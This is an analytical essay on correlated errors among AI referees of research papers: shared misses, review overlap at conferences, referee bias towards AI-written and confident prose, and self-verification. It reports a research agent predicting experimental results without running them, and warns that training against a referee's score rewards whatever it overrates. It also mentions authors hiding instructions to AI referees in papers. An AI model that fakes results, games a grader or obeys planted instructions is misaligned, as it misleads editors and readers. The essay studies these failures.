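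Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Programmers from different universities still made faults in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others.

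Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one fairly small programming problem and may not extend to others. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, later experiments gave similar results.

Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three programs in their experiment would have done under majority voting. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Similarly, an editor choosing between one good AI referee and a panel of three ordinary ones can't assume that the panel will be more reliable, even if panels do better on average.

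### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same pool of programmers working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. If *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ are the failure rates of methods A and B on a given input, then

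chance that both fail = (average of *θ*ₐ) × (average of *θ*ᵦ) + covariance of *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ

The covariance is positive if the two checkers tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which means the checkers fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose one checker misses 60% of the errors in one third of a collection and finds all the others, and a second checker does the same with a different third. Each misses 20% of the errors, but they never miss the same one.

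A text-only referee and an agent that reruns the code might come close to this on some faults, since each can detect things the other can't. But nobody can assume a negative covariance without measuring it. Littlewood and colleagues thought no real software project could justify the assumption, and considered a positive covariance more likely. Even if the covariance is positive, two checkers that use different methods should do better than two that use the same one, provided the methods are equally good on average.

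That condition matters when choosing a second AI referee. Two checkers of the kind that struggles with the hard errors together miss 12% of errors. Replacing one with a checker whose mistakes are unrelated, but which misses 70% of all errors, makes the panel more varied but raises the share that both miss to 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. So an editor needs to know each checker's recall as well as how much its mistakes overlap with the others'.

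### Robust results and illusory ones

Philosophers of science have considered the same problem for theories and experiments. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) defines a result as robust if several independent methods all lead to it. Wimsatt's argument for trusting such results is partly arithmetical. If each step of a five-step argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 41% chance of containing a mistake. If five independent arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

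The second figure depends entirely on the assumption of independence. When people wrongly take methods to be independent, Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness, and he gives an example from evolutionary biology. Biologists had long argued over group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps whole groups survive and multiply. Of twelve mathematical models by biologists on both sides, almost all implied that group selection would rarely matter. But when Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles, it had strong effects and could even outweigh opposing selection among individuals.

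Wade reexamined the models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model contained at least three of the five, and five models contained them all. Each assumption was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker than it is. One was that groups could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups, although differences in reproduction are the stronger force in evolution. Wimsatt thinks the modellers overlooked the problem because they were all used to treating a group as just a collection of individuals.

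The models were different enough to look like independent evidence, but a thirteenth built the same way would probably have agreed with them. Only an experiment that didn't rely on those assumptions exposed the mistake. If AI referees from several developers had all learned the childcare paper's statistical mistake from published papers, their agreement would likewise only reflect what those papers got wrong. Stegenga and Menon argue more generally in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials or theories without being independent in the sense that the probability calculation requires.

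### When varied evidence confirms less

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found an exception to the apparent rule that an editor should prefer reports from two different checkers to two reports from the same one. In their model, scientists test a hypothesis by looking for a result that it predicts. The hypothesis starts out with a 50% chance of being true. The result occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false.

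Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. An unreliable instrument gives positive reports at random, 20% of the time, whether or not the result has occurred. The scientists get two positive reports, either from one instrument used twice or from two separate instruments.

| | One instrument, used twice | Two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of two positive reports if the result occurred | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 23.2% | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² = 13.0% |
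| Chance of two positive reports if it did not | 0.8 × 0.2² = 3.2% | (0.8 × 0.2)² = 2.6% |
| Probability of the hypothesis after both reports | 80% | 77% |

The single instrument gives slightly stronger support because its second report is also evidence about the instrument. An unreliable instrument rarely gives two positive reports in a row, so after two, the scientists can be 76% confident that the instrument is reliable. With separate instruments, they can be only 46% confident in each. In general, one instrument is better when the chance that it is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a negative report, is more than one half. Here both chances are 0.8, so the product is 0.64.

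This doesn't contradict the earlier calculations, because they treated the checkers' error rates as known, so agreement could reveal nothing new about the checkers. By contrast, Bovens and Hartmann's scientists start out knowing very little about their instruments.

The exception also depends on the assumption that unreliable instruments report at random. An AI referee that has learned a faulty statistical rule will apply it every time it reviews the same paper. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), Claveau replaced the random instruments with systematically biased ones and found that two independent sources were then better than two fully dependent ones. Exceptions reappeared when Claveau allowed for partly independent sources, but Claveau and Grenier later explained that this happens only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

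An actual AI referee has both kinds of fault. Part of its output varies at random from run to run, and part reflects fixed habits from its training. Running it ten times on the same paper can show whether a criticism was a fluke. But if it passes the childcare paper's statistics all ten times, it may just be missing the same error each time.

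## How far AI checkers share mistakes with one another

Most tests so far of how strongly AI checkers' failures correlate have used questions with known answers. These questions have little to do with research papers, but they make it easy to see when two models get the same question wrong. Studies of reviews are closer to the real task, but most count the criticisms that two reviews share, not the faults that both missed.

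### Questions with known answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models guessing among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with a similar design agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and designs. If that pattern holds for AI referees, replacing weak referees with strong ones will produce fewer but more similar errors.

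A model's name is also a poor guide to how much it differs from other models. A Google model and one from the company Writer each failed about 22% of the questions on a leaderboard, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that they gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of those. Neither company had announced any connection between the models. An editor who chose that pair for variety would have little more than a single checker.

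*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong, out of more than 12,000 on a test called MMLU-Pro. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from that level to 100%. When all 37 models choose the same "wrong" answer, they may share a misconception or the answer key may be mistaken, and the same doubt arises with planted errors.

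Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of four tests. In two, the model reads a short text and a statement, then decides whether the text implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had already answered each question in these three tests, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. In the fourth, the model picks the better of two chatbot replies, and the correct choice comes with the test.

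| Test | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number of judges, out of nine | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and statement, first set | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Text and statement, second set | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Two hypotheses | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Two chatbot replies | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

These correlations are not far below the 0.5 used in the previous section's invented examples. By that section's formula, a correlation of 0.39 means that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three unrelated ones. The best single judge did about as well as the vote or better on every test, but an editor would need the correct answers to identify that judge.

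Agreement among the nine judges was also weaker evidence that an answer was right than it seemed. In the first test, all nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that nine unrelated judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such questions.

People's mistakes were less alike than the models'. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 unrelated ones. On the first test, judges with unrelated errors should have scored about 94% by majority vote. The models fell short of that, and how much people disagreed about each question explained only 7% of the shortfall. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's argument that separate programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Kohli counts a question that people find easy and every model finds hard as a shared failing,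 while Eckhardt and Lee would call it a hard question for that kind of program.

The results suggest that drawing AI referees from several model families does little to prevent shared mistakes. In the first test, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 unrelated judges, a lower figure than for the original nine. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

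None of this evidence comes from paper review. Choosing among two or three options gives a model few ways to be wrong, while a referee can write about anything in a paper. Kohli also selected questions for the first three tests so that a third were ones people disagreed on a lot, and the majority answer to such a question may not be correct. These disputed questions can't fully explain the correlation, because it was highest on the fourth test, which has definite answers. The models tested are also older than the ones people now use as referees.

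### Reviews of the same paper

The best-known figures for reviews come from Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, in which two AI reviewers overlapped by 21% and two human reviewers by 3%. The percentages refer to pairs of criticisms, one from each review. A pair counts as a match if both make the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching and agreed with people on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

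The gap is partly due to the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms and made 4.2 on average, while the human reviewers made 8.8. About a quarter of a human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another human's review, so two human reviewers shared roughly 2.3 criticisms, or 3% of the 77 possible pairs (8.8 × 8.8). If each had cut their list to 4.2 criticisms and kept all the shared ones, the same 2.3 matches would be 13% of about 18 pairs. The limit could therefore explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The scientists who rated the reviews also complained about the repetition in 28 of their comments.

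Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared whole reviews instead of single criticisms. They had AI systems write new reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared these with the conference's own reviews. They used a model that turns each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and wording, and scored the similarity of each pair of reviews on a scale with a maximum of 1.

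| | Reviews from the conference | Reviews by the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of the same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.47 | 0.55 (Claude), 0.65 (GPT-5.1) |

The second row is more worrying than the first. Two reviews of the same paper should have something in common, but high similarity between reviews of different papers suggests that the AI systems were making stock remarks. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

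The effect was much weaker in reviews that people had submitted. Among all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, those a detector labelled fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. People who use AI to write reviews choose different models, give them different instructions and often add their own points, which probably explains why their reviews vary more than the output of one fixed system.

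Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human reviewers' scores at only 0.15. The 0.49 figure doesn't directly measure shared errors, because two reviewers who both recognise a good paper will also give it similar scores. But if the AI reviewers agreed mainly because they recognised good papers, and human reviewers could recognise them too, the AI scores should have matched the human scores more closely. The AI reviewers apparently shared some standard that the human reviewers didn't.

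How people build an AI referee affects how varied its reviews are. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that searches the literature before it writes. On a measure of how much reviews of the same paper vary, the system scored 0.31 and human committees scored 0.43. Models fine-tuned for reviewing scored 0.01 to 0.02, so their reviews of a paper were nearly interchangeable. Training on AI-written reviews seems to reduce variety further. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models trained on such reviews gave more uniform ratings and wrote more similar reviews, and that earlier exposure made them more susceptible to these effects the next time. The study covers two rounds of training on one family of models. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, so future AI referees may well learn from reviews that AI wrote.

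### What has happened at conferences

Nobody knows exactly how many conference reviews AI now writes. Baumann and colleagues' labels classify 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two other detectors. GigaCheck flagged 16.5% of that year's reviews and 16.8% of the next year's, while MELD flagged 44.6% and then 62.7%. Part of the difference is that MELD also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished. It flags almost no reviews from before 2023, so its high figures are probably not due to false alarms about purely human writing.

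Gusev's main subject is critique overlap. A model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems that each review raised, then grouped the ones that different reviewers of a paper had in common. The overlap of two reviews is

overlap = problems that both raise ÷ problems in the shorter list

If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. From 2020 to 2025, average overlap at ICLR stayed between about 9% and 11%. It was 12.0% for the 2026 conference and 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in November 2026. The last two figures are the most comparable, because Gusev collected both sets of reviews at the same stage of the process.

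| Average at ICLR | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems raised per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems raised by three reviews together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems added by the third review | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The rise is large in relative terms, but reviewers still mostly raised different problems. An author with three reviews received about 5% fewer distinct criticisms than they would have without the rise.

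AI-written reviews account for part of the change. Gusev sorted pairs of reviews by how many of the two MELD had flagged.

| Reviews flagged in the pair | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

Some papers may receive both more flagged reviews and more repeated criticisms, so Gusev also compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two flagged reviews was still 4.5 points higher than the overlap between two unflagged ones.

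Gusev tested several other explanations for this gap. AI-written reviews might be easier to match because they use similar words, so Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of older human reviews while keeping their substance. Their overlap rose by less than one point. MELD might also flag reviewers who raise obvious problems whether or not they use AI. Gusev therefore took the reviews from 2020 to 2023 that MELD rated most AI-like, nearly all written before ChatGPT. These overlapped no more than the others, or even less. The gap was similar when GigaCheck flagged the reviews instead. Both the gap and the rise from 2026 to 2027 also appeared when each of three other models repeated the analysis on a sample.

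These controls are good evidence that AI-written reviews of a paper repeat one another more than human ones do, but AI-written reviews don't explain the whole rise in overlap. Overlap rose by 9.3 points across all pairs and by 3.7 points between two unflagged reviews, so the other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews. Gusev suggests, as speculation, that some reviewers take their points from a model and write them up in their own words, which no detector of AI-written text could catch. A study by Ghosh and colleagues that Gusev cites gives some indirect support for this. It found that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, and that the share of such criticisms in a sample of ICLR reviews rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in the same year.

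Another possible cause is a change in the review form, which asked for "weaknesses" in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027. The new wording may have steered reviewers towards the same main faults, though Gusev did not test this. It could explain some of the rise over time, but not the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews, since both used the same form.

Models did nearly all the work in this study, including writing the code and the paper. The grouping of problems is the weakest step because only other models checked it. If models are generally quicker than people to treat two differently worded complaints as the same problem, the measured overlap is too high. This bias alone would not make the overlap jump from one year to the next.

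*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026 in which acceptance rates and average scores were similar whether or not reviewers were allowed to use AI. The organisers took nearly 17,000 papers whose authors accepted some AI use by reviewers and randomly assigned a tenth of them to a policy that banned it. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% for the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use AI.

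Many reviewers in the trial broke the policy they were assigned. Under the ban, 22.5% of the reviewers who answered a survey admitted to using a language model. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper or polish their prose but not to criticise the paper, and 36.5% of the reviewers under it admitted to at least one forbidden use. The organisers also hid instructions in the files of papers under the ban that would make a model insert two telltale phrases, and these phrases appeared in about 1.5% of the reviews. A detector classed 59% of the sampled reviews of papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for papers left under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared a fair amount of AI use with somewhat more, so any effect of AI use would appear at perhaps a fifth of its true size. Even so, the average scores were so close that a large effect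 is unlikely.

The trial doesn't conflict with Gusev's findings, because it did not measure whether reviewers raised the same problems, and reviews can become more alike without changing the average score. The trial's scores also show no sign that AI use made a paper's reviewers agree more. If it had, and individual scores still varied as widely, the papers' average scores would have been more spread out under the permissive policy. Their standard deviation was 0.72 under that policy and 0.74 under the ban.

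### Shared criticisms and shared misses

Critiques can overlap because the referees are good, so overlap is not a defect in itself. If a paper has ten faults and two referees each find all ten, their critiques overlap completely and no fault gets past them. If each finds only two, with none in common, their critiques don't overlap at all, yet both miss the same six faults. In the childcare case, three AI referees who all object that the analysis treats mothers in the same state as unrelated have done their job. If all three overlook the problem, a measure of overlap can't detect the failure, because none of their reviews mention it.

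Some of the rise at ICLR could have come from models getting better at finding real faults between 2026 and 2027, since reviews written with their help would then have converged on those faults. Gusev measured whether reviewers raised the same problems, not whether the problems were real. The similarity scores in Baumann and colleagues' study have the same limitation, and the ICML trial recorded neither errors nor overlap. The general tests do measure shared mistakes, but on quiz questions and short texts. Only two of these studies have data on what several AI referees all missed in research papers.

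Kim and colleagues' results give one estimate of how often AI reviewers miss the same problems, though they did not present them this way. On average, a single AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that had passed all three steps of the scientists' rating, and missed 63.7%. If the failures of different AI reviewers were unrelated, two of them would both miss 0.637² = 41%, and three would all miss 0.637³ = 26%. The three together actually missed 41%, so they were worth about two unrelated reviewers. The same calculation for all the human criticisms, good and bad, also gives about two. This estimate is rough, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms may have noticed a problem and left it out. It is still higher than the one reviewer's worth that the 21% might suggest.

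The other is Litvak's test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, which provides the best evidence that AI checkers don't all miss the same errors. The best system found 71 errors, and the others between them caught 22 of the 29 it missed. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

Their failures were nevertheless far from unrelated. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard missed between 29% and 70% of the errors. If their failures were unrelated, the share that all eleven missed would be the product of their miss rates:

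0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Out of 100 errors, that is about 0.015. The actual number was seven.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the eleven include the same model with different settings and several models from the same developer. A fairer version keeps only the best OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and the two commercial review tools. If their misses were independent, the chance of all five missing an error would be 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 ≈ 0.02, or about two errors in total, but all five missed at least seven.

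This result could arise just because some errors are harder to find than others, without any deeper similarity between the systems. All seven errors were omissions, which leave no contradiction in the paper. If a model that only reads the paper has almost no chance of detecting them, adding another system of the same kind won't help, whether the cause is the errors' difficulty or a shared blind spot.

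A less troubling explanation is that some test items were faulty. Litvak checked only some of the 100 planted errors by hand. At the rates Nguyen and colleagues found in their own test, about five of the 100 would not be errors and about a dozen would be doubtful. Every competent referee would pass over a deletion that did no harm, and this would count as a shared miss. But the missing disclosures in Litvak's test are a real fault, so faulty items probably don't explain all seven shared misses. Litvak has published the altered papers, so psychologists could settle the matter by judging those seven deletions.

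Pooling also did well in this test because a single system's finding was enough to count. A majority vote can reject a correct answer that only a few systems give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

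An editor who pools AI reviews faces the same difficulty. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, counting repeats, or about 364 per paper. The best system made 512 of them. Finding the 22 extra errors would mean reading the other 3,129 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of those were wrong. Discarding comments that only one system made would shorten the list but also lose the errors that only one system found.

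## Whether AI referees favour AI-written papers

An AI referee may share habits with the AI system that wrote the paper, as well as with other referees. It may favour prose like its own and score the paper higher than the research deserves. It may also miss a mistake that it would have made too, such as the faulty statistics in the childcare paper. An editor could deal with the first problem by having every paper reworded, but that wouldn't help with the second.

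### A taste for AI prose

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models favour text by other language models. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI referees do the same with research papers. They gave a model the source file and an AI review of each of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, and had it rewrite the paper without any new experiments. AI referees then scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and referee, rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents per paper. It also made the papers more alike, with the average similarity of abstracts and introductions across papers rising from 0.497 to 0.529.

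The rewriting model was given the review and could address its criticisms, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of prose. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results did not support. The 0.45 points therefore measure what an author can gain from an automatic rewrite aimed at an AI referee, and only part of that may come from the wording. GPT referees tended to raise their scores more than Claude referees did. Both rewriting models were GPT models, so GPT referees may favour prose from their own model family, or they may just respond more to any rewrite. The experiment had no Claude rewriter to distinguish these explanations.

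Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had a model polish the phrasing of human-written papers while keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. The gain is smaller than the one Baumann and colleagues found, but it is better evidence about the effect of wording.

Part of the preference seems to be for confident writing. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR papers in a more confident style and in a more cautious one, and told it not to change the claims or evidence. Claude wrote both versions, so a general preference for AI prose can't explain a difference in their scores. The researchers counted a paper as accepted if it scored above 4.5 out of 10.

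| Referee | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Three open-weight referees also preferred the confident versions. Rewrites that imitated native or non-native English made little difference.

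The referees seem to penalise caution more than they reward confidence. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six referees scored them below the originals. Only two of the six scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The other four gave no clear bonus to Claude's wording, but this is weak evidence against a general preference for AI prose because the rewrites left more than half of the sentences unchanged.

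#### Whole papers by AI systems

Li and colleagues also compared complete papers. Their research agent, built on DeepSeek models, wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. A DeepSeek referee accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Referees built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the AI-written papers, so the gap was not just due to bias towards text from the same model family. To save time, the agent predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The referee saw only the text, and therefore accepted papers with the same fault as the childcare paper's made-up employment file.

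People disagreed with the referee more often than they agreed with it. In 15 pairs of papers on the same topic, they preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. But Li and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest gaps in score, where the referee was most likely to be wrong, so people might disagree with it less often on a typical pair.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a starker reversal with literature reviews. Experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but an AI judge gave them an overall Elo rating of 310, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. A gap that wide means the judge would almost never choose a human-written review over one of GPT-5.2's. The judge agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the right papers, but much less about whether the sources supported its claims.

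Not every AI referee prefers AI-written papers, since the best one in *Science or Slop?* usually favoured the human paper. The human papers in that study had all been accepted, while Li and colleagues took theirs from submissions, so the quality of the human papers may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

#### Trying to remove the preference

King and Worthington faced the same problem when they used an AI judge to compare human and AI reviews. They chose a judge from a different developer, which removes any preference for text from its own model family but not a preference that all families share. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their test for favouritism among AI judges. King and Worthington also had Claude reword the human reviews, which deals with a shared preference for AI phrasing.

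A conference could have one model reword every submission before an AI referee reads it. Human and AI papers would then differ much less in style. The model might introduce errors, so someone would have to check each reworded paper against the original.

### Errors that the author and the checker share

Direct tests of shared errors in research papers seem to be rare, and most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. One model answered each problem and another judged whether the answer was right. They measured the benefit of checking as

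gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model gets 60% of problems right, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Across families, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

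Checking helped most with mathematics and logic. A checker can confirm a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but it can't confirm a fact that it doesn't know. Many faults in papers probably also take knowledge to detect. For example, a referee can't object to the childcare paper's p-value without knowing the statistical rule that the author broke.

Lu and colleagues' results could still reflect a preference for familiar reasoning. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of shared errors. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged unlabelled wrong answers from all six. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the researchers found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. If a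 model would accept half of another's comparable mistakes, it would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

A model's preference for its own wording is unlikely to be the main reason. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. Hiding the author's answer from a checker therefore helps little if the checker would make the same mistake anyway.

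A model can still find some of its own mistakes if it does something different when checking its work. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can focus on one claim, look up its source, recompute a number or investigate why several attempts disagree. Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptances by having the model name a visual detail that would settle the question, then look for it without seeing either candidate answer.

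#### The nearest test, and a better one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to the experiment an editor would want. It used 30 pieces of software work produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in new sessions. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude on a measure combining precision and recall.

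Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Both models found 41% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for two separate Claude sessions. One review from each model together found 56.7% of all the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors rather than from combining different models. Song also discloses that the Claude sessions have no raw output on record, which makes their results hard to verify.

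The larger limitation is that the errors were planted rather than made by Claude, so it had no special reason to overlook them. Testing whether AI referees miss the kinds of errors they make themselves would require mistakes that models made unprompted.

1. Agents from several model families write papers on the same research questions and hand over their code and logs.
2. Experts find the mistakes, with the help of executed checks. AI referees take no part in this, because any error that they all miss would drop out of the count.
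3. A model from another family rewords every paper, so that the referees are not responding to style.
4. Referees from each family review every paper several times.
5. The researchers compare how often referees miss errors by their own family and by others.

The last step needs care because some models' mistakes are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and that checkers have more trouble finding the errors that remain. The invented figures below show how this could mislead.

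| | Errors missed in family A's papers | Errors missed in family B's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Referee from family A | 55% | 30% |
| Referee from family B | 45% | 40% |

On average, the referees miss 47.5% of the errors in their own family's papers and 37.5% of those in the other family's. The 10-point difference comes from failings that a referee shares with the AI that wrote the paper. Referee B misses fewer errors in its own family's papers than in A's, but this doesn't show that it is free of such failings, because A's errors are harder for every referee to find.

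The papers in *Into the Unknown* would be a good starting point because they already provide most of what the first step requires. Having experts find the errors would take the most work.

### Revising until the referee is satisfied

Some researchers already use AI referees on their own drafts. In *what to do about ai referee reports*, Gans says he always does this before sending a paper out, and finds that AI reviews tend to raise the same points. Turner recounts that Paul Bloom, a journal editor, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had asked it sooner. An author who runs the studies an AI referee asks for may well end up with a better paper.

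But an author can also raise the score without improving the research, most simply by asking for another review. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each referee review the same ten papers ten times, and found that a paper's scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the same arithmetic as for the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test, an author who could submit the best of ten reviews would gain on average roughly 0.7 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.9 with Gemini without changing the paper. Both gains are larger than the 0.45 points from Baumann and colleagues' rewrites. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI referees in their papers, which most conferences forbid.

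Li and colleagues had a model revise rejected papers in response to AI reviews. After one revision, average scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for AI-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written ones. Some of the improvement was real. The reviews of the AI-written papers had raised 174 issues that editing could fix, and people judged that the revision had improved 81 of them. Another 56 issues needed more than editing.

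Part of the rise was probably luck. Only papers with low scores went on to the next round, and a paper that scored badly by chance will tend to score higher next time even if nobody changes it. Resubmitting some papers unchanged would have shown how much this mattered. After two rounds of revision, the referee had accepted every AI-written paper, although nobody had run any of the papers' experiments.

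If an author uses an AI referee to revise a paper, even honestly, the same referee becomes less useful for checking that paper afterwards. Suppose a draft has ten errors and the referee always finds the same seven. The author fixes those seven, which makes the paper much better. If the journal then runs the same referee, the referee will report no errors, and the editor will learn nothing about the three that remain.

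King and Worthington's proposal for an official reviewing prompt, as Turner describes it, is meant to guard against this. The editor would also get an AI review from a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases. The private prompt would make it harder to tailor a paper to particular instructions. It would do less about a model's general biases, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same bias towards confident wording when they varied the prompt. Baumann and colleagues' rewrites raised scores from both GPT and Claude referees, so switching to another developer's model may not remove the advantage either.

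Training a model on a referee's score would repeat this process many thousands of times. The model writes papers, the referee scores them, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned high scores, whether that was running better experiments or using confident wording. Errors that the referee misses don't lower the score. Checking beforehand that the referee's scores agree with experts' scores isn't enough, because training changes the papers and favours any kind that the referee overrates.

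Jin and colleagues saw a milder version of this without any training. They had models check and revise their own answers over five rounds, using the verdicts as feedback. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. The models corrected fewer than 6%.

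## Checks that do not rest on a language model's judgement

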